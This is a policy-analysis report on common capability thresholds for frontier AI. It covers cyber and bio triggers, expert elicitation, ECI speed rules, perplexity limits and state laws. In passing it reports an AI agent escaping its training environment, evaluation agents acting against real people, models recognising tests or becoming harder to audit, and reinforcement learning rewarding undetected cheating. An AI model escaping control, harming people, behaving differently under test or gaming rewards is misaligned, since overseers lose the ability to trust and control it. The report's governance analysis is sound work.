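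Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would make a lucky result less likely to trigger safeguards. A model given ten attempts would need three completions. Mythos Preview would have met this requirement with its first result of three in ten, while GPT-5.5 would have fallen one short with two. However, the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's result on the same simulation as three in ten, which would have been enough. With so few attempts, a single run can determine whether a company has to strengthen its safeguards.

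Missing a danger is the more serious error. After ten failures, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and after five it could be as high as 52%. The proposed rule would leave a model that failed five times below the trigger, even if it could break into the network half the time.

A better rule would have a third outcome for unclear results. A model would count as below the threshold only if the upper end of the interval for its success rate fell below an agreed rate. If it had no successes but too few attempts to meet that test, the developer would have to run more attempts or apply the safeguards as a precaution. Partial progress could show which models need more attempts. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and a model that regularly reaches the eighth should be run more than ten times.

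The token budget could also cause evaluators to miss a danger. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model which fails with 100 million tokens may succeed with more, and they fix the budget so that results stay comparable. But if tokens become cheaper, the same budget will cover a smaller share of what a criminal can afford. On AISI's harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run cost an estimated $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9. Evaluators could run a second test with a budget in dollars to see what an attacker could buy.

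### How much the estimates can bear

Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all the numbers are the paper's own estimates, meant as illustrations of the method. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion. Some of them look easy to check. For example, the baseline implies that even without AI, attackers disrupt critical infrastructure six times a year at a cost of $3 billion each time, and attacks that large and frequent would be hard to miss.

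The paper estimates Mythos Preview's chance of breaking into a large company in two ways, with very different results. The simulation gives 60%. Multiplying estimates for each phase of such an attack, most of them from a study of ransomware, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues call the discrepancy an open question. With the lower figure, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

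Better data would help but is hard to get. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that many organisations don't share data on breaches, and that attackers keep adapting, so models built on past attacks soon go out of date. One attack can also spread to connected systems. Anterola and colleagues add up the ten types as if they were separate, though they acknowledge that a ransomware attack, for instance, can start with stolen passwords.

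Most of these problems don't change the conclusion about public access. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds an estimated $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion a year in cybercrime damage, well above the $1 billion benchmark. Phishing alone would exceed the benchmark if AI increased the number of attempts by just over 1%. The conclusion holds partly because the benchmark is so low. It is 0.2% of estimated cybercrime damage, so almost any tool that criminals found useful would exceed it, perhaps including translation software. If nearly every useful model exceeds the benchmark, a company can't use it to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

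The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders, who can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and test how much it matters. About 73% of the added harm comes from simple, common attacks, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from these attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

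This test is too narrow, because defensive AI could also prevent attacks that would have happened anyway. If it prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion in damage, it would cancel out the $67.9 billion. Nobody has shown that it does, but the paper can't establish that public access causes net harm without estimating this benefit.

The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that counts damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up the damage from a year of mostly small incidents. Anterola and colleagues answer that they use the legal figure only as a rough reference, and that exceeding it doesn't mean an incident covered by the law has occurred.

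The figures look much less alarming under the law's measure, which is harm per incident. If every attack did the average harm for its type, only two of the ten types would exceed $1 billion. The calculation implies that public access to Mythos Preview would add one successful attack of those two types about every 380 years. It also implies about one more successful attack through a software supplier every three years. Those attacks average $500 million in harm, so some might exceed $1 billion. Governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same table, depending on whether they mainly fear a catastrophe or widespread fraud.

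*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, and notes that one risk can involve many interacting scenarios. For cyberattacks, evaluators could report at least the expected annual damage and the chance of a single very large incident, with a range for each. Anterola and colleagues follow a method that calls for such ranges, but they postponed that step.

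### A higher trigger for late 2026

Since April, the best models have moved well beyond "The Last Ones". A trigger at the first full completion would still be a useful minimum, because it would require basic safeguards from every developer whose model reached that level, including developers of smaller or downloadable models. But it can't distinguish between frontier models, so a common minimum would also need a higher trigger for stronger safeguards.

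The table compares two OpenAI models on harder tests. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network | No completions | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench, full attack workflows | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |

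Zero Energy separates the two models most clearly. Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, so its true success rate is very likely above 70%, and the models would fall on different sides of almost any cut-off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped Astra's twelfth run, so AISI didn't leave out a failure. The network is also more secure, which makes it closer to the "hardened targets" in OpenAI's Critical definition.

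In July, Anterola and colleagues judged that a common threshold at the Critical level was impossible because Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no equivalent. Zero Energy suggests a way around this. Companies don't need similar definitions if they can all run the same test and agree on what a pass requires them to do.

It is too early to adopt Zero Energy as a common trigger, though. The first results from AISI covered only OpenAI's models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither of those two models completed the institute's hardest range, but Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. The network also had no security team watching it, and GPT-6.2 Astra benefited from a setup error. AISI would first need to correct the error and test the strongest models of several companies.

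Irregular's tests measure smaller differences. A company could set a trigger at, for example, 50% on CyScenarioBench, but it would have to defend that number, which Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid. FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are also unreliable for ranking AI models, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so a company could use a first success there as the trigger for the next level.

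A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the test, Zero Energy, to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had spent five months building it. Companies that agreed on a common minimum would also have to agree on who builds the next test and how early that work starts. The old triggers should stay in force when companies add a higher one. Otherwise, the minimum would rise whenever models improved, and a dangerous ability would stop requiring safeguards once it became common.

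Relying on one institute also risks leaving no tester available. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because of an incident it reported in August, in which its own agents acted against real people. It could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. If release had depended on an AISI test, OpenAI would have had to wait or release the model untested. A second qualified tester would reduce this risk and could also provide the independent replication that "The Last Ones" lacked in July.

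### Why biology has no common threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, but counted casualties instead of dollars. The researchers expected agreement to be easier in principle here than elsewhere, because the companies' wording is already similar at the lower level. They still could not set a trigger, because neither existing tests nor past attacks show how much an AI model raises the chance that an attack will succeed.

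An attacker must succeed at every stage of a biological attack, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. The main obstacle is information at some stages and hands-on skill, physical materials or official checks at others.

Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting through an information stage and a 10% chance at each of three practical stages. The chance of getting through all four is 1 in 2,500. An AI model that gave the attacker perfect information would raise that to 1 in 1,000. A model that doubled the chance at each practical stage would raise it to about 1 in 310, even if it gave no new information. A test that covers only information would therefore miss the more dangerous model.

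Existing tests mostly have this gap. AI models now score near the maximum on written questions about the early stages. On a virology test that also covers practical knowledge, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, so the test can still measure some improvement. There are no agreed tests of AI models for the last stages. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but other researchers can't repeat them, and the results don't follow a steady trend. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, which could reflect a real decline, chance or the model recognising that it was being tested.

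The practical stages may not remain strong barriers. Anterola and colleagues cite research on laboratory automation and biological design software that could turn some practical problems into information problems. They also note that an attacker may have more than one way through a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the attacker has a 19% chance of getting through, so a calculation that includes only one route underestimates the danger.

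Cyber researchers can check their estimates against thousands of real breaches, but biology researchers have almost no such record because sophisticated biological attacks have been rare in modern times. An expert can estimate how likely a novice would be to succeed at a particular stage, but nobody can check that estimate against past attempts. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not estimate the number of attempts or the casualties per attack.

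They do describe what a threshold would look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much an AI model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if it at least doubled the overall chance of success in at least a tenth of those scenarios. The help would also have to come mainly at the practical stages, so that a model couldn't cross the threshold just by answering textbook questions well.

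This trigger measures a ratio rather than expected harm. Doubling a 1-in-a-million chance adds far less danger than doubling a 1-in-100 chance, but both would count equally. A regulator would still need the missing estimates of attempts and casualties to compare biological risk with cyber risk, or to judge how much protection is justified.

### How experts could supply the missing estimates

The method for collecting such estimates comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit that also scored the companies' frameworks. Their method has six steps:

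1. Choose a set of realistic attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the stages of the attack and the harm.
3. Estimate each number for a world without AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each number changes as those test results improve.
6. Combine the answers into an overall estimate with a range.

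The fifth step is the one that biology lacks. Instead of judging a particular AI model, experts take a test task and imagine a model that can solve it, and everything easier, more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely an attacker with that model would be to get through one stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Evaluators can then use these estimates to look up a new model's risk from its test scores, without consulting the experts again.

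Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between these two. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. During the discussion, skilled forecasters question the experts' reasoning, which helps reduce overconfidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that regulators of nuclear power plants also rely on expert estimates of rare accidents. However, those regulators know much more about how a reactor can fail than anyone knows about AI-assisted attacks.

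The final step uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the result each time. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so that it reflects a consistent view. The output could be, for example, a 10% chance that the model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success.

With a small panel, a single expert could then decide whether a biological threshold applies. The cyber version of this method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used nine experts to estimate how much AI helps. In a biology panel of that size, each expert would supply about 11% of the simulated scenarios. One expert who was convinced that a model more than doubled the chance of success would trigger the threshold, even if the other eight disagreed. That may be the right level of caution for a mass-casualty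 weapon, but whoever picked the panel would greatly influence the result. With 20 experts, each would supply only 5% of the scenarios and could not trigger the threshold alone.

Finding 20 experts would be difficult. They need to understand both AI and biological weapons, and Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to have this combination than to know both AI and cybersecurity. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Anterola and colleagues also want people who know how real weapons programmes and biological defences work, and some of those people can't speak freely about what they know.

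AI models could take over some of this work. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and its estimates followed a similar trend to those of one of two human groups. The model rated AI's success on one set of hacking exercises as less significant than the human experts did, so relying on its estimates could set a threshold too high. In biology, researchers would have even less evidence for deciding whether the humans or the language model was right.

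Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They altered three of twelve estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data. Their simulations also probably underestimate risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, as would be the case with biological weapons. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

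A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is studying these problems for the EU, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling. The consortium could make faster progress by comparing experts' predictions with the results of safe experiments. For example, experts could predict how much an AI model would help novices with a harmless laboratory task before a trial measured it. Researchers could then give more weight to the experts who predicted well. Such trials would test the experts' judgement on the practical skills that today's written tests leave out, although they can't show how often a real attack would succeed.

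## Common thresholds based on the pace of AI progress

Expected harm doesn't work as a common unit for AI research automation, because automated research could lead to harm by several paths. It could make every other danger arrive sooner, including AI that helps with cyberattacks and weapons, and leave defenders less time to adapt to each new model. Developers might also understand the new models less well and lose control of them. Anterola and colleagues think nobody can yet model these paths, because nothing like this has happened before, so they measure the speed of AI progress instead. Under their proposed common minimum, a developer crosses the threshold when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

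In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared limit on how capable models become, regardless of how fast they improve. It would measure capability by how well a model predicts text.

### Where the fivefold rule comes from

Anterola and colleagues built their rule from the companies' existing thresholds, which differ in both speed and duration. Anthropic's is double the normal rate of progress over a year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". To compare them, the paper calculates how much progress each would add to what the trend would have produced anyway:

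Extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × duration

Progress at double speed for a year adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of ordinary progress. Progress at five times the normal speed for three months adds (5 − 1) × 3, which is also 12. This holds whether capability normally grows by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year, though with a constant percentage the formula applies to the logarithm of capability.

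The two thresholds match only if "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 months' worth of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The derivation also assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average from 2018 to 2024, the baseline period originally used in Anthropic's policy. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the best score rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and by 15 points in 2024, Anthropic's threshold would require 10 extra points and OpenAI's would require 15, even with "several months" taken to mean three.

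A developer can also make just as much extra progress without ever reaching fivefold speed.

| Speed relative to trend | Duration | Extra progress | Does the fivefold rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 1 year's worth | Yes |
| 4 times | 4 months | 1 year's worth | No |
| 2 times | 12 months | 1 year's worth | No |
| 4 times | 12 months | 3 years' worth | No |

Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because only a more capable model could cause such a speed-up. A developer that has promised to act at double speed should have no objection to a common minimum that applies later, so the rule is easy to accept. It is also weak, because a developer could make four years of progress in one year and stay below it, while Anthropic's own threshold could already have applied at double speed.

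A rule that counted extra progress directly would fit the paper's derivation better. For example, the threshold could be a year's worth of extra progress within any 12 months. Every row in the table would then count as a crossing.

### How the ECI would measure speed

The rule needs a score that goes back far enough to show a trend and still has room to rise. Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI. They also considered METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, but by May 2026 its task suite contained only a few tasks that frontier models couldn't do.

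The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model has taken only maths tests and another only coding tests, a third model that has taken both can link their scores.

To apply the rule, an evaluator compares a company's newest frontier model with the company's most recent frontier model that is at least three months older. The evaluator divides the points gained by the time between the two releases to get the current speed. If that is at least five times the baseline speed, the company has crossed the threshold.

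As with uplift, the baseline has to stay fixed. If a company's progress sped up by 50% every year, after four years it would be about five times as fast as at the start, but only 1.5 times as fast as the year before.

The method can still miss a short burst of fast progress. If a company releases frontier models six months apart, and it progresses at the normal rate for the first three months and at five times that rate for the next three, its average is only three times the normal rate.

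### The Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161, using scores from its system card. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and scored 145, because Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, was only two months older than Mythos Preview. The gain of 16 points in 134 days is equivalent to 43.6 points a year.

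For the baseline, they used the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score also rose by 16 points, but over 357 days (16.4 points a year). Progress up to Mythos Preview was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline (357 ÷ 134), well short of five times. A comparison with Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29.

The researchers extracted these scores from a PDF and warn that they are imprecise. If each score could be off by one point, the main ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4, so progress would still be more than two but less than five times as fast as the baseline.

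Anthropic's own threshold was much closer to being met. At the baseline speed, the score would have risen 6 points in 134 days, so 10 of the 16 points gained were extra. Doubling the baseline speed for a full year would produce 16.4 extra points. Anthropic had made 61% of that extra progress in 37% of a year, and could have completed the doubling by continuing at 1.6 times the baseline speed for the other 231 days. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to trigger the common minimum.

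This doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold in April. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July, compares current progress with the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that pace was above 21.8 points a year, 43.6 was less than double. But Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed doublings, so the company doesn't have to wait for a full year of data. By November, it was warning investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Outsiders would have had no such warning under a common minimum set at fivefold speed.

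### The same test on Epoch's scores

Scores for newer models come from Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic calculates its internal version from different benchmarks, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Epoch's scale can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 161 on Anthropic's.

Epoch's own scores allow a rough test of the whole industry. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when it was released that month, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had reported in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that rate can serve as a baseline.

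| Comparison on Epoch's scale | Gain | Time | Points per year | Multiple of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2 | 20 points | 356 days | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 points | 67 days | 27.2 | 1.9 |

Neither figure is close to five, and the second covers too short a period for the rule to apply. The rule is also meant for one company's models at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so OpenAI's gain since September was also about 5 points. With this baseline, a company would have to gain 17.5 points in three months to cross the threshold. Starting from 174, it would need to score above 191 by early February 2027.

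The choice of baseline matters more than the errors in the scores. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, which puts the rate in the first row between 16 and 23 points a year. But before progress accelerated in 2024, the best score was rising about half as fast as it has since. Against that earlier baseline of 7 points a year, the progress in the first row would be 2.9 times the trend instead of 1.5. Companies that agreed on the fivefold rule but not on the baseline period could therefore disagree by a factor of two about the same model.

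### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The proposed rule applies when a model causes progress to speed up, but the ECI test measures only how fast scores rise. Scores can also rise faster because a company uses more computing power or finds a better training method. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a separate analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three and again linked it to reasoning models.

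The same explanation may apply to Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. But the data are sparse, and even if Anthropic did start later, AI assistance may also have contributed. After Mythos Preview was announced, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

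Internal data could help determine what caused a jump in AI capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. With these figures over time, an auditor could check whether a jump in capability followed a rise in AI's share of the work or a rise in computing power. Epoch AI has used data on training compute to estimate how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better software, but these estimates don't show whether people or AI improved the software.

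Anterola and colleagues suggest that a common minimum may not need to settle what caused progress to speed up, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare for new dangers whatever the cause. Having less time is a good reason to test models more often and strengthen defences against misuse. It is a weaker reason to require safeguards designed for AI that does research, such as detailed logs of what AI agents do, because a company that had sped up mainly by buying more chips might not need those safeguards yet.

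### Late signals, delayed releases and changing scores

A measurement of the pace of progress is always out of date, because the improvement from one model to the next happens before the newer model can help with research. Progress may be even faster by the time anyone calculates the score. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason why every company should be willing to accept the rule. It also means the warning comes late, since a company that has just crossed the threshold has already made 15 months of ordinary progress in three months and has a stronger model to continue with.

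Companies could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. The calculation uses release dates because companies don't always publish when a model became available internally. With Anthropic's baseline, a gain of 31 points in 134 days would be 5.2 times the trend. If the company released the model 30 days later, the gain would be only 4.2 times the trend. A delay for safety reasons would have the same effect. While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, its public scores could stop rising even if its internal models keep improving. Auditors would need the internal scores and dates.

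The scores can also change. Epoch has to add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, and it has changed its statistical method. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Changing the units would not affect the result, because the rule divides one speed by another, but new estimates for individual models can. Anterola and colleagues used a score of 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's scale, while oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's December figures, gives 140. If only that score changed, the baseline would rise to 18.4 points a year and Mythos Preview's ratio would fall from 2.66 to 2.37.

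Such changes are probably too small to affect whether a company is found to be moving at five times the trend. Anterola and colleagues cite research showing that the slope of the ECI depends little on which benchmarks it includes. They are less sure about the effect of test software and computing power, which may help newer models more than older ones. Evaluators could reduce both problems by recalculating old and new scores together with the same method.

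### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

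Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They say OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its training environment. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because the proposal doesn't include a numerical limit that a developer could exceed.

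The suggested measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each before seeing the token. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

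OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

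*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, but expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit at the same time. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

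This approach would give an earlier warning than the ECI rule. A developer can measure perplexity before the later stages of training and stop there, whereas the ECI requires a model that can already take the tests.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

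First, loss doesn't capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage reports:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

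From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points with almost no change in loss. That is nearly a year's progress at the baseline speed that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic's scale. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Loss also barely differed between Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140.

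OpenAI's longer record supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better measure of recent progress than it was of progress between 2023 and 2025.

The second drawback is that a developer can change its loss by altering how it structures training or formats the test text. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss alone would push developers to expand reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One danger is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, can also reward cheating that the developer fails to notice.

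Data on downloadable models suggest how much progress could continue under a perplexity limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly reasoning models gain ECI points when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. They improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, from 14 ECI points a year to about 7. Ivanov doubts whether the result would transfer, because developers under a limit would probably put more effort into other methods.

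Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also offers to share data with OpenAI and other developers. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside companies as well.

### Which yardstick is harder to game and easier to audit?

| | Speed on the ECI | Limit on perplexity |
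|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All stages of training, but only skills that the benchmarks test | Pretraining only |
| When a developer can check it | Once a model can take the tests | Before the later stages of training |
| Ways to game it | Delay a release, or train a model to do well on the benchmarks | Change the test text or the tokens, or move effort to reinforcement learning |
| What an auditor needs | The finished model, plus internal dates and scores | The pretrained model and text that it has never seen |

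The ECI is easier for outsiders to check than perplexity, because anyone with access to a released model can run public benchmarks on it. Companies rarely give outsiders their pretrained models, so an auditor would need their cooperation to measure perplexity. The Rupture Brief and oaoage report that each company currently uses its own code for the test. Outsiders can therefore compare how quickly two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small.

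Differences in how models split text into tokens make the figures even harder to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, although both predicted the word equally well.

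An auditor could solve this problem by calculating loss per character instead of per token and testing every company's models on the same text. The auditor would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly so that it didn't end up in training data. The auditor would also depend on each company to submit the right model, since a company could submit a weaker one to appear further from the limit.

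Publishing the results can also give competitors a clearer view of a company's progress, as Pachocki acknowledged of OpenAI's figures. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge can make developers less careful. An auditor could avoid most of this risk by announcing only whether a company was within the limit.

Auditors could also combine the two measures by checking internal models' perplexity after pretraining and their ECI after reinforcement learning. A company that stayed within the perplexity limit by shifting effort to reinforcement learning would then still show a rising ECI score.

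## What the law requires and whether a common minimum should be mandatory

No law yet requires AI developers to use the same capability thresholds or tests. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Under these rules, each developer chooses its own thresholds. A state can therefore fine a company for breaking a strict promise while a competitor that promised very little stays within the law.

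### The three state laws

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, in a form the code prescribes |
| Who checks | The attorney general can sue, but there are no routine inspections | The same, plus a new state office | An independent auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office, which receives full reports |
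| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

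California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect model weights and use outside assessors. The law doesn't prescribe a capability threshold, a test or an assessor, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

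Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller companies that train equally large models have some duties too, such as reporting serious incidents, but the main penalties in all three states apply only to large developers.

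New York's original law was stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that New York and California now require the same frameworks and transparency reports.

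New York still differs because it has a specialised office within the state's financial regulator that can write rules and ask for more reports. The office probably couldn't impose a common threshold, because the amended law, published by the New York State Senate, refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reported that New York requires a single audit, but the amended text of New York's law does not require one.

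Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can read unredacted documents, though a company may require them to read on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a firm like Accenture, which is both Anthropic's evaluator and a major customer.

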